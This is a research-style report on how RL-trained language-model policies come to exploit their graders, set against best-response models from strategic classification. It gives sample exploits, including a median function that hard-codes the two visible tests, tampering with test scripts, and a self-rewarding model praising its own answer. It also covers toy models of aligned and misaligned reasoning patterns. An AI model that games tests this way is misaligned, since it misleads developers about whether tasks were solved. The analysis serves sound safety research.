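# Gradient Adaptation and Best Response: How Trained AI Policies React to the Scores They Are Trained On

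## Background: scoring rules, strategic agents and trained policies

Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects change their features, at some expense in money or effort, to get a better decision. A classifier here is any rule that turns a description of somebody into a decision, such as a bank's lending rule or a university's admissions formula. Whoever builds one from past data assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, but people who know what the rule rewards have a reason to change. Wadia, Dandi and Jordan (2024), in *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning*, give the example of a poverty index with a cut-off for welfare. When the cut-off was introduced, scores across the population formed roughly a bell curve. A decade later, the whole peak of the curve was on the qualifying side.

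AI developers face a version of this problem in training. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. If some bad answers score well, the model can end up producing those. The theory of strategic classification may not predict when this will happen, because it assumes that people consider every option and choose the best one, whereas training changes the model in small steps, each computed from answers the model has already produced.

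### The applicant's problem

Take a bank that lends by credit score. An applicant arrives with true features $x$: income, outstanding debt, number of credit cards and so on. The bank has published a rule $f$, which returns $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for rejection. Before applying, the applicant can change the features from $x$ to some other $x'$, at a cost $c(x, x')$ in money and trouble. The applicant's problem is then

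$$\max_{x'} \; f(x') - c(x, x').$$

The $x'$ that solves it is the applicant's best response: the action that maximizes payoff, net of cost, against the rule now in force.

Suppose the bank approves at 680 points and the applicant has 640. Signing up for several new credit cards, a trick used as an example in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021), raises the score to 685 and costs 0.4. Paying off an old debt raises it to 690 and costs 1.5. Doing nothing yields $-1$, getting the cards yields $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and paying off the debt yields $-0.5$, so the best response is to get the cards. If the cards were unavailable, the applicant would pay off the debt, since $-0.5$ is better than $-1$. Going from rejection to approval is worth 2, so a rejected applicant takes the lowest-cost route to approval if it costs less than 2, and otherwise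 does nothing, as does an applicant who already qualifies.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. (The paper's opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, but a school that selects on it will soon have applicants whose homes are full of unread books.) Jury, here the bank, moves first and publishes $f$. Contestant, here the applicant, sees $f$ and then picks $x'$. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. Because the bank knows the cost function, it can work out how applicants would respond to any rule and choose the one that leaves it best off after they respond. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

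The bank's payoff in this game is its accuracy, measured on the features people had before they changed anything. Suppose that a cut-off of 680 points separated the applicants who would repay from those who would not, that opening new cards is the only way to raise a score, and that anybody can gain up to 45 points this way for less than 2. The bank should then raise its cut-off to 725. Everyone who started at 680 or more can still reach it, and nobody else can. Accuracy is perfect again, but some good borrowers have to open cards they have no use for.

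Opening the cards is gaming because it changes what the bank sees without making the applicant more likely to repay. Paying off the debt is improvement, which *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) defines as action that raises both the observable features and the true attributes behind them. In Hardt and colleagues' game, everyone is judged by their original features, so any change counts as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) do distinguish the two in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* Their student divides a fixed amount of effort between studying and various forms of cheating, and the teacher looks for a grading scheme that makes studying the student's best choice. The student still finds the optimal division under any scheme.

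A lot rides on the cost function. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, finds two families in common use. In one, the cost grows with the distance between $x$ and $x'$. In the other, every state has a price and the applicant pays the difference, so that going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever 50 books cost. Podimata also reports that the vast majority of the literature has agents best-respond, usually to a rule they know completely. That has not changed much: *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives the common formulation as a Stackelberg game in which Contestant always best-responds. Time hardly enters into it. As Zrnic and colleagues point out, the usual model treats the response as instantaneous, so the bank posts a new rule and the very next applications already reflect the best reply to it. (With the poverty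 index, the shift took years.)

### A model that learns from test results

A developer first pretrains a large language model to predict text from a huge, varied collection of documents, then trains it further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model from September 2026, describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning to make the model an assistant that behaves as the company intends. Reinforcement learning has become a key part of this later training.

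In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over actions in a given situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes it $\pi(a \mid s)$, for action $a$ in state $s$. For language models, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the entire reply as the action. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that make it up. Given a programming task, a policy therefore assigns a probability to every possible program, and nearly all of these probabilities are tiny. The policy at the start of reinforcement learning is called the initialization.

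Programming is popular for this kind of training because a computer can grade the work. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) builds tasks from real repairs on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its pipeline takes a change that fixed a reported problem, separates the fix from its tests, and returns the code to its broken state. A test script counts as valid only if it fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. The model gets the broken code and a description of the problem, and its reward depends only on whether the tests pass.

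In each training step, the policy attempts a task several times. Each sampled attempt is a rollout, and the grader gives it a numerical reward. The training procedure then shifts the model's parameters slightly to make rollouts with rewards above the average for their task more probable and the rest less probable. The updated policy makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such run, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. For competition programming problems, the grader checked the code against a fixed set of test cases. To save time, the developers drew rollouts in blocks of 8,192 and made sixteen updates from each block, so the last of these updates used answers from a policy fifteen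 updates old. For the better-known DeepSeek-R1, they first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, so reinforcement learning started from a different policy.

Tests check a program at a few points only. Suppose a task calls for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the prompt shows the two tests that will decide the reward: `[3, 1, 2]` must give 2, and `[4, 8]` must give 6. This program earns full marks:

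```
def median(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]: return 2
    if xs == [4, 8]: return 6
```

It returns nothing for any other list. An exploit is behavior like this that scores highly without doing what the designer wanted the score to measure. Reward hacking is learning to use an exploit. The definition does not require an intention to cheat.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea with two rewards. The proxy reward is 1 if the tests pass. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem, and training never uses it. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack. The median program fits this definition, and a few hidden tests would expose it.

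In a passage quoted by Taucher (2025), Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes hard-coding, where the program directly outputs the expected values, from special-casing, where the program is too narrow to solve the problem in general. The line between them is blurry, so this report calls both "special-casing the visible tests". This is one of the milder exploits; the Qwen Team's list also includes looking up the original repair and tampering with the tests. Special-casing can raise a program's test score without making the function work, roughly as opening credit cards can raise a credit score without paying off a debt.

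### Two ways of reacting to a score

| | Applicant who best-responds | Policy in reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the rule | The whole rule, before acting | Rewards of its own rollouts, plus any tests the prompt shows |
| Options compared | Every possible $x'$ | The rollouts just sampled |
| Speed | One jump, at once | Thousands of small parameter steps |
| Starting point | True features $x$, which matter only through the cost of leaving them | The initialization, which determines what the first rollouts look like |
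| Cost of moving | $c(x, x')$, in money and effort | A penalty for departing from a reference policy, or nothing |

The two costs are less alike than the table suggests. The applicant's cost exists whether or not the bank considers it. The policy's cost exists because the developer adds it to the training objective, normally as a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference policy, often the initialization. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a penalty for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference. The penalty doesn't depend on how much effort a response takes. Learning a two-line code exploit incurs a large penalty if the reference policy would almost never write those lines, while learning an elaborate exploit incurs a small one if the reference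 already produces it now and then.

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy can also be very small, or absent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty on any particular behavior kept changing during the run. Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent work drops the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. Even then, the size of the steps and the number of rollouts limit how far the policy moves.

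One can still model a trained policy as a best responder, as Wang and Huang (2026) do explicitly in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their AI agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among many aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers, and it chooses the allocation that maximizes a weighted sum of the results. They require only that the system behave as if it carried out this maximization. This is a standard position in economics, where a model is judged by how well it predicts, even if it describes the mechanism incorrectly.

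That defense is reasonable, but it depends on whether the predictions come true. Five million rollouts is a lot of search. If training reliably finds the highest-scoring behavior, it hardly matters that it does so in small steps. If training instead settles on behavior that only scores better than the initialization, a best-response model will predict exploits that never appear and may miss the ones that do. So when does the best response to a scoring rule predict the behavior of a policy trained on that rule?

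## What the best-response assumption requires of an agent

The applicant's problem fits on one line, $\max_{x'} f(x') - c(x, x')$, but it predicts what an agent will do only if the agent

- knows the rule $f$,
- compares every option within its budget,
- pays a cost that runs from a fixed starting point,
- moves at once, and
- breaks ties in a way the designer knows.

Researchers probably keep these requirements in large part because each one lets the designer calculate something. A policy in training meets none of them exactly, and some departures matter more than others.

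### What the designer gains, and what a policy does instead

Because applicants know the rule, the bank can predict who would end up approved under it without trying it on anyone. A policy usually learns about its grader only from its rewards, and a pass/fail grader gives one bit per rollout. Even if the prompt shows the tests, the policy must write a program that exploits them before training can reward doing so.

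The assumption that applicants compare every option also simplifies the bank's problem. Suppose every state has a price and applicants pay the difference. They will all head for the cheapest approved state, so the rule affects who gets in only through that state's price. The bank can therefore consider only rules of the form "approve everyone above price $t$" and search for the best $t$. Hardt and colleagues turn this into an efficient, nearly optimal algorithm, which works even where the underlying notion of a good borrower is computationally hard to learn. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. The argument for using a price threshold fails if applicants overlook the cheapest approved state.

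Training compares only the rollouts the policy has just sampled. Local search can go wrong even in a much simpler process than training a policy, where a simulated applicant has the whole rule and seeks approval by gradient ascent on its features. In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026), such a search found only some of the points open to gaming. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) reports that it sometimes changes the features more than approval is worth.

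The fixed starting point limits gaming. The bank could safely raise its cut-off to 725 only because applicants would add at most 45 points to their true scores. The nearest equivalent in training is a KL penalty against a reference model that never changes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the most common arrangement, usually with the instruction-tuned model as the reference. Developers of reasoning models often drop the penalty or update the reference instead. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its initial distribution anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers did, because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate the loss and the updates shrink. In the bank example,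 a reset would let an applicant who had already gained 45 points gain another 45 from the new score.

An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows that the path can matter even when the optimum does not change. Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is its reward, and then rescales. If training reaches that optimum, makes it the new reference and repeats, then after $i$ rounds the policy is

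$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\, e^{\,i\,r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the original reference. Keeping $\pi_1$ as the reference throughout and weakening the penalty to $\beta/i$ has exactly the same optimum. A perfect optimizer would end up in the same place either way. In Ackermann and colleagues' training runs, weakening the penalty did better than leaving it alone, but resetting the reference did better still. They suggest that resets keep the policy near the good region it found in the previous round.

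The best-response assumption has an agent adapt instantly, so the designer doesn't have to ask when gaming will start. For a trained policy, this is often the practical question. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied it in *SimHack* with 325 training runs on programming tasks whose graders had known loopholes. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts use an exploit. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes reached onset later than one that hacked less, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different steps. Changing the curriculum over the same set of tasks let them train for 96.6% longer before onset. The loopholes and the rewards for using them were the same under both curricula, so a best-response analysis would have predicted the same behavior.

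The standard model breaks ties by assuming that an applicant who gains nothing by moving stays put, so when the bank rejects someone, it knows it is seeing their true features. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, drop this assumption and let an applicant with no route to approval move to any features within reach. A rejected file could then have come from any applicant able to present it, and in the worst case the bank's mistakes grow by a factor proportional to the largest number of distinct feature vectors that can pass for the same one.

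A pass/fail grader produces many ties. The program that special-cases the two visible tests for the median and a program that really computes the median both earn 1. Without a KL penalty, the best-response model doesn't determine which one the policy will learn. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) examines what happens under GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, which gives every accepted answer to a prompt the same credit. The answer that starts out more likely appears in more rollouts, so it gets more reinforcement and its lead grows. When several accepted answers start out equally likely, chance determines which one comes to dominate. The paper is about correct answers crowding each other out, but its argument relies only on the grader accepting them, so it should also apply to exploits. An honest solution that the policy already finds easily can crowd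 out an exploit that earns the same reward, and the reverse can happen if the exploit starts out more likely. The argument treats each prompt separately, but an exploit that works on thousands of prompts might become more likely on all of them together. Deng and colleagues include such spillovers in their simulator.

### The manipulation graph and the training path

Many papers replace the cost function with a graph. Each node is a feature vector, and an edge from $x$ to $x'$ means that an applicant with features $x$ can present $x'$. Zhang and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea as a "reporting structure" in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*. They point out that with a yes-or-no decision, a cost matters only in whether it is smaller than the gain, so it is enough to list the moves worth making.

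The example has three nodes, with edges $x_1 \to x_2$ and $x_2 \to x_3$. Half the population has features $x_1$ and deserves rejection, and the other half has $x_2$ and deserves approval. A rule that approves $x_2$ makes no mistakes on past data, but then everybody at $x_1$ presents $x_2$, and the rule is wrong half the time. The better rule approves only $x_3$, where nobody starts. People at $x_2$ then present $x_3$ and are approved, while people at $x_1$ can only present $x_2$ and are rejected, so the rule makes no mistakes.

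This works because an agent moves along at most one edge. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) derives this limit from costs, where the cost of reaching a node is the total along the shortest path to it. If approval is worth 1 and each edge costs 1, two edges cost more than approval is worth. One edge leaves the agent with $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as staying put, so it moves only because the model breaks ties in favor of approval. Under these assumptions, if some rule in a known set $\mathcal{H}$ makes no mistakes once agents respond to it, a learning algorithm can keep its own mistakes to the order of $\Delta \ln |\mathcal{H}|$, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbors any node has.

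The model has hardly changed since. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) still assume that the designer knows the graph of possible moves, and that each agent moves to an approved neighbor if there is one and otherwise stays put. They defend the known graph as natural when experts can list the moves, such as the credit-related actions open to a loan applicant.

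One could try to draw a graph like this for a policy, with kinds of behavior as nodes and an edge between two behaviors if a policy that mostly does one also does the other often enough for training to reinforce it. Say that $x_1$ is an honest attempt that fails, $x_2$ is special-casing the visible tests, and $x_3$ is tampering with the test script so that all tests pass. Edges connect $x_1$ to $x_2$ and $x_2$ to $x_3$, but not $x_1$ to $x_3$. If the reward is the share of tests passed and half the tests are visible, the three behaviors earn 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent that takes one edge from $x_1$ stops at $x_2$. Training moves the policy to $x_2$ and then samples again from there, with $x_3$ now one edge away, so the one-edge model understates the gaming.

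Adding an edge from $x_1$ to $x_3$, and in general connecting any two nodes that have a path between them, fixes the graph for the original grader but not for one that gives a score of 1 only if every test passes. Under that grader $x_2$ scores 0, so training does not move the policy there and the policy does not discover $x_3$. The repaired graph still counts $x_3$ as reachable, so it overstates the gaming. No single graph works for both graders, because how far training can move a policy depends on the scores of the intermediate nodes, whereas a manipulation graph is supposed to be the same for every rule the designer might choose.

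A policy can also miss an exploit that would take little effort to write. The special-casing program for the median is only two lines long, but if the policy samples $K$ rollouts per prompt and would write such a program with probability far below $1/K$, the program will probably not appear in a given batch. As Lochab and colleagues note, an answer that the policy does not sample gets no reinforcement, however well it would have scored.

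*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a study of human agents with psychological biases, names the two resulting errors. Over-defense is guarding against manipulation that doesn't happen. If nobody opens the extra credit cards, a bank that has raised its cut-off to 725 turns away every good borrower between 680 and 724. Under-defense is guarding only against rational manipulation when people go further, for instance because they dread rejection. A developer who takes best response literally risks both errors. They might harden a grader against exploits that the policy would never have sampled, and leave a distant exploit open because no single step leads to it.

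### Noisy agents and hidden rules

In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) question whether people best-respond exactly. If applicants did, they would either move exactly to the cut-off or not move at all, leaving a spike of scores at the cut-off and a gap just below it. American credit scores from 2003, when 620 was a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, show neither. The researchers concede that there could be other reasons, such as lenders using different cut-offs. Letting costs vary between applicants doesn't fix the prediction, since it changes who moves but not where they go. The paper also cites a field experiment in Kenya, in which an app paid participants if it guessed that they were high earners. Participants who saw the rule's coefficients tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying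 amounts. Those who didn't see them often failed to get even the direction right.

Their other objections are about the conclusions a designer would draw from the assumption. If everybody best-responds, some cut-off remains optimal on the data it produces, but if any fraction of applicants, however small, never responds to the cut-off, no such cut-off exists and a bank that keeps retraining will swing back and forth between cut-offs. Jagadeesan and colleagues also compare exact best response with a broad class of other models in which nobody puts more effort into gaming than approval is worth. Exact best response leads to the highest cut-off, and so to the greatest burden on qualified applicants.

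They propose "noisy response" instead. If the true rule has parameters $\theta$, each agent best-responds to $\theta + \eta$, where $\eta$ is mean-zero random noise. If the cut-off is 680, one applicant might aim for 672 and another for 691. The spike and the gap disappear, and a stable cut-off exists even if some people never move. But each agent still finds the exact optimum for the rule it perceives, in one move from its true features. The errors are also centered on the true rule, which seems a poor description of a policy, whose errors are biased toward what the initialization already does.

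*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) hides the rule from applicants. They see a sample of other people's features and decisions, fit their own estimate of the rule, and best-respond to the estimate. Even a good estimate can lead to a far worse result than the real rule. Suppose the bank's cut-off is 725 but applicants believe it is 720. Everyone who can reach 720 stops there, so the bank rejects all the good borrowers between 680 and 724. If applicants believe it is 730, the bank loses only the good borrowers from 680 to 684, who give up because they can't reach 730.

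Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the designer's error the price of opacity. It can be negative when the applicants' mistakes cancel the designer's. On loan applications from the lending site Prosper, the increase was about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples and about 4 when they saw 4,096. With few examples, the opaque rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom an open rule would have approved.

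Like a policy, these applicants must learn the rule from data, but their examples come from the whole population. A policy's examples are its own rollouts, so it learns nothing about how the grader responds to behavior it has never tried. Ghalme and colleagues also still assume a known cost, a fixed starting point and a single optimal move. Podimata reports that no model of partial information has become standard. There are several others, including one in which agents respond to an average of past classifiers. *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (2024) comes closer to a policy's position, with agents who know the rule only around their current features. They extrapolate from that and best-respond to their estimate, which may not be a best response to the rule itself if the rule is complicated. Even these agents go straight to the best point on their estimate, whereas a policy takes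 a small step and samples again.

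## How one gradient step changes a policy

Suppose a policy has only a few possible answers to a prompt and keeps one adjustable number, a logit, for each. If answer $i$ has logit $\theta_i$, the policy gives that answer with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

This is the softmax function, which language models use to turn scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. Here, each action is a whole answer. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, the policy's average reward is $J = \sum_i p_i r_i$. Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to its effect on $J$.

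Raising $\theta_i$ slightly increases $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and decreases every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_i p_j$. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - J).$$

The term $r_i - J$ is the answer's advantage. A best responder only needs to know which answer has the largest advantage. For a policy in training, $p_i$ matters just as much, because the update comes from sampled rollouts. Answer $i$ appears in a fraction $p_i$ of them, and each appearance changes its logit in proportion to its advantage, so a rarely sampled answer gets few of these changes.

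A difference in probability can easily outweigh a difference in reward. If the average reward is 0.8, the logit of an exploit that earns 1.0 and has probability 0.001 rises at a rate of 0.0002. The logit of an ordinary answer that earns 0.81 and has probability 0.5 rises at a rate of 0.005, which is 25 times as fast.

### How long an exploit takes to win

Suppose a grader scores each answer by the share of tests it passes, and a policy can give one of two answers. A faithful solution passes 80% of the tests and scores 0.8, and an exploit passes all of them and scores 1.0. A best responder switches to the exploit at once.

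Let $p$ be the probability of the exploit. The average reward is $0.8 + 0.2p$, so the exploit's advantage is $0.2(1-p)$ and the faithful solution's is $-0.2p$. Multiplying by the probabilities, the exploit's logit rises at the rate $0.2p(1-p)$ and the other logit falls at the same rate. The gap between them, which equals the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, therefore widens at $0.4p(1-p)$. A change in the log-odds changes $p$ itself by a factor of $p(1-p)$, so

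$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.4\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Integrating from a starting probability $e$ up to one half, which is also the threshold that defines onset, gives a time of

$$T = \frac{1}{0.4}\left[\frac{1}{e} - \frac{1}{1-e} + 2\ln\frac{1-e}{e}\right].$$

For small $e$ the first term swamps the others, and an exploit that starts out a hundred times rarer takes roughly a hundred times as long. From $e = 0.01$ the time is 270 units, and from $e = 0.0001$ it is about 25,000. (Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, 270 units would be 2,700 steps.)

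Most of the time passes at the beginning. Going from 1% to 2% takes 129 of the 270 units, while going from 10% to 50% takes only 33. A developer plotting the share of rollouts that use the exploit would see a nearly flat line and then a steep climb, even though the reward for the exploit never changed.

The factor $p_i$ is partly a product of how one measures the size of a step. Plain gradient ascent looks for the largest gain in reward per unit of change in the logits. But when an answer is very rare, even a large change in its logit hardly alters what the policy does. The natural gradient looks for the largest gain per unit of change in the policy's probabilities, with small changes measured by KL divergence. In the softmax case this correction cancels the $p_i$, and each logit rises at the rate $r_i - J$. The probabilities then follow

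$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - J).$$

Biologists and game theorists call this the replicator equation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes how each strategy in a population grows at a rate proportional to its payoff relative to the population's average. The solution is $p_i(t) \propto p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}$, which is the previous section's formula for repeated optimization under a KL penalty, with $t$ in place of $i/\beta$. In discrete steps, it becomes the multiplicative weights rule of online learning.

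In the two-answer example, the exploit's log-odds now rise at a constant rate of 0.2 however rare the exploit is, so the time for its probability to rise from $e$ to one half is $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$ divided by 0.2.

| Exploit's starting probability | Plain gradient | Natural gradient | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 33 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 270 | 23 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 25,000 | 46 | 0 |
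| 0.000001 | 2,500,000 | 69 | 0 |

The columns use different measures of step size, so only comparisons within a column mean much. If a developer makes an exploit a hundred times rarer before training, from 1% to 0.01%, the wait becomes 93 times longer under the plain gradient but only twice as long under the natural gradient.

Unlike both, GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of rollouts. If one rollout in a group of 16 uses the exploit and the rest are faithful, the exploit's advantage is just under 4, whether the reward gap is 0.2 or 0.002. Small gaps therefore matter more than in the formulas above. Rarity still slows learning, because a group has to contain the exploit before training can reinforce it. If the exploit's probability is 1%, about one group in seven contains it, and at 0.01%, about one in 625 does.

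### Failures, faithful solutions and exploits together

Early in training, many answers are wrong. Geodesic, an alignment research group, added failure as a third outcome in a set of toy models from July 2026. Failing earns 0, a faithful attempt earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve 80% of the tasks, and a hack always earns 1. If the policy starts equally likely to be faithful and to hack, following the exact gradient leads it to the hack. If the hack starts rare enough, the policy learns the faithful solution first, then moves to the hack if training continues.

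In this setting, the update rule can also make the highest-reward answer less likely. Suppose the policy now fails 20% of the time, solves the task faithfully 78% of the time and hacks 2% of the time. The average reward is 0.644, so the hack has the largest advantage, at 0.356. But its logit rises by only 0.007 per unit of time, while that of the faithful solution rises by 0.122. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the faster growth of the faithful solution lowers the hack's probability by about 0.0012 per unit of time. Under the replicator equation, it would rise by 0.0071. A falling hack rate early in training is therefore weak evidence that the reward discourages hacking. The rate can fall just because the policy is getting better at the task, then start rising once few failures are left.

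In this idealized setting the policy does reach the highest-paid behavior in the end. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove it for a policy that is a weighted mixture of fixed component policies,

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and the weights $w_i$ are a softmax of adjustable logits. (The examples so far are the special case where each component always gives the same answer.) If training follows the exact gradient of average reward in continuous time, and the components do not all earn the same, the weight of every component that earns less than the maximum goes to zero.

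So gradient adaptation and best response agree in the limit, at least for this model. There are no local optima where the policy could get stuck, because a softmax gives every component some probability and the best one always has a positive advantage. But the theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes, and the table shows how long it can take. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole run lasted 10,400 steps. If a run ends on the flat part of the curve, a best-response model will be completely wrong about the resulting policy, even though it correctly predicts where training would eventually lead.

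The second half of the theorem deals with ties. Among components that earn the maximum, the one that starts out more likely keeps gaining on the others. Geodesic gives a short proof for single answers. If $a$ and $b$ both earn the maximum $r^*$, the logarithm of the ratio $p_a/p_b$ is the difference between their logits, and it changes at the rate

$$p_a(r^* - J) - p_b(r^* - J) = (p_a - p_b)(r^* - J).$$

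As long as any worse answer has some probability, $r^* - J$ is positive, so whichever of the tied best answers is ahead moves further ahead. This is the crowding-out that Lochab and colleagues described for accepted answers, and here we have its exact rate. Once the average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum, 100 units of training can multiply the ratio by at most $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, so most of the lead builds up earlier, while the policy still fails often. Under the natural gradient, the logits of tied answers rise at the same rate, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes.

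Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motives. In its last toy model, an AI has three patterns of thinking. One usually fails at the task. The other two, labeled aligned and misaligned, succeed equally often in training but behave differently elsewhere. Because these two earn the same reward, the one that is more common at the start gains on the other. Three simulated runs with different initial shares of the two had identical reward curves, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well outside training. A best-response analysis can't predict which pattern will gain, since both are best responses.

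### What sampling adds

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a finite number of rollouts. In the update formula, the share of sampled rollouts that gave answer $i$ then replaces $p_i$, and the average reward in the sample replaces $J$.

Suppose two answers, $a$ and $b$, each have probability 0.1 and receive a reward of 1, while all other answers receive 0. The exact gradient would raise both logits equally. But a group of eight rollouts could easily contain two $a$'s and no $b$'s. The sample's average reward is then 0.25, so at a learning rate of 1, $a$'s logit rises by $\frac{2}{8} \times 0.75 = 0.19$ and $b$'s does not change. At the next step, $a$ is 21% more likely than $b$, so it will probably be sampled more often.

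Geodesic simulated this with RLOO, which matches GRPO if training makes one update per batch and does not divide by the standard deviation. Twenty runs from the same symmetric starting point ended at different mixtures of the two good answers. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the spread because they keep the sampled updates closer to the exact gradient.

Chance also matters when rewards are unequal. When Geodesic ran the faithful-versus-hack model with small batches and large steps, runs from the same starting point sometimes produced a wide range of policies after the same amount of training. In some cases, a few sampled runs found the hack early and learned it, even though the exact gradient would have left the policy faithful at the end. The starting probability therefore gives a developer only the odds that training will produce an exploit within the budget, and a single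 clean run is one sample of the possible outcomes. This may be why onset varied when Deng and colleagues repeated the same recipe.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example of how sampling can change what a policy learns. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, 60 times, and let the model set its own reward by naming a number from 0 to 9 after each answer. Half the runs used one wording of the request for a number and half used another. All the runs started from the same model and saw the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, but the trained models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, some wrote hyphenated nonsense, and one praised its own answer as a complete draft worthy of full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it exaggerates the effect of sampling because the model that assigned the reward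 was itself changing, so an early accident could alter what later training rewarded. With a fixed test script, chance can affect which behavior the policy learns, but not how much reward the script gives each behavior.

### Shared parameters

A language model has no separate logit for each answer. Every answer depends on the same weights, so a step that makes one more likely also changes the rest. To first order, the logits then move according to

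$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \sum_j K_{ij}\,p_j\,(r_j - J),$$

where $K_{ij}$ measures how much a step that raises the logit of $j$ also raises that of $i$. The separate-logit model has $K_{ii} = 1$ and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $K$ is called the neural tangent kernel, and Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, uses it to analyze how updates spread through a language model.

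The terms with $j \neq i$ can be much larger than an exploit's own term. Suppose the exploit has probability 0.0001 and advantage 0.3, which gives it a push of 0.00003. If a related answer has probability 0.2 and advantage 0.1, and a tenth of each push on that answer carries over, the exploit gets another 0.002, about 67 times its own push. The carry-over can also be negative. A real network therefore follows neither column of the table exactly, and an exploit's probability can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with its score. Adam, the usual optimizer, also divides each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, which can speed up a parameter whose gradients are small but steady.

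To build a model in which sharing decides the outcome, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 transcripts by two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt is labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses when it is labeled "Distribution: B". Bob does the opposite. The questions are the same under both labels, and every answer begins with the character's name. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

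They then ran reinforcement learning on A-labeled questions only, with a reward for correct answers. After training, the model nearly always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma's 65%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Accuracy on B fell because the training changed the choice of character, which the two kinds of prompts shared. If each prompt had its own logits, training on A could not have affected B. The same pattern appeared in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when the characters differed in the language they reasoned in instead of their names.

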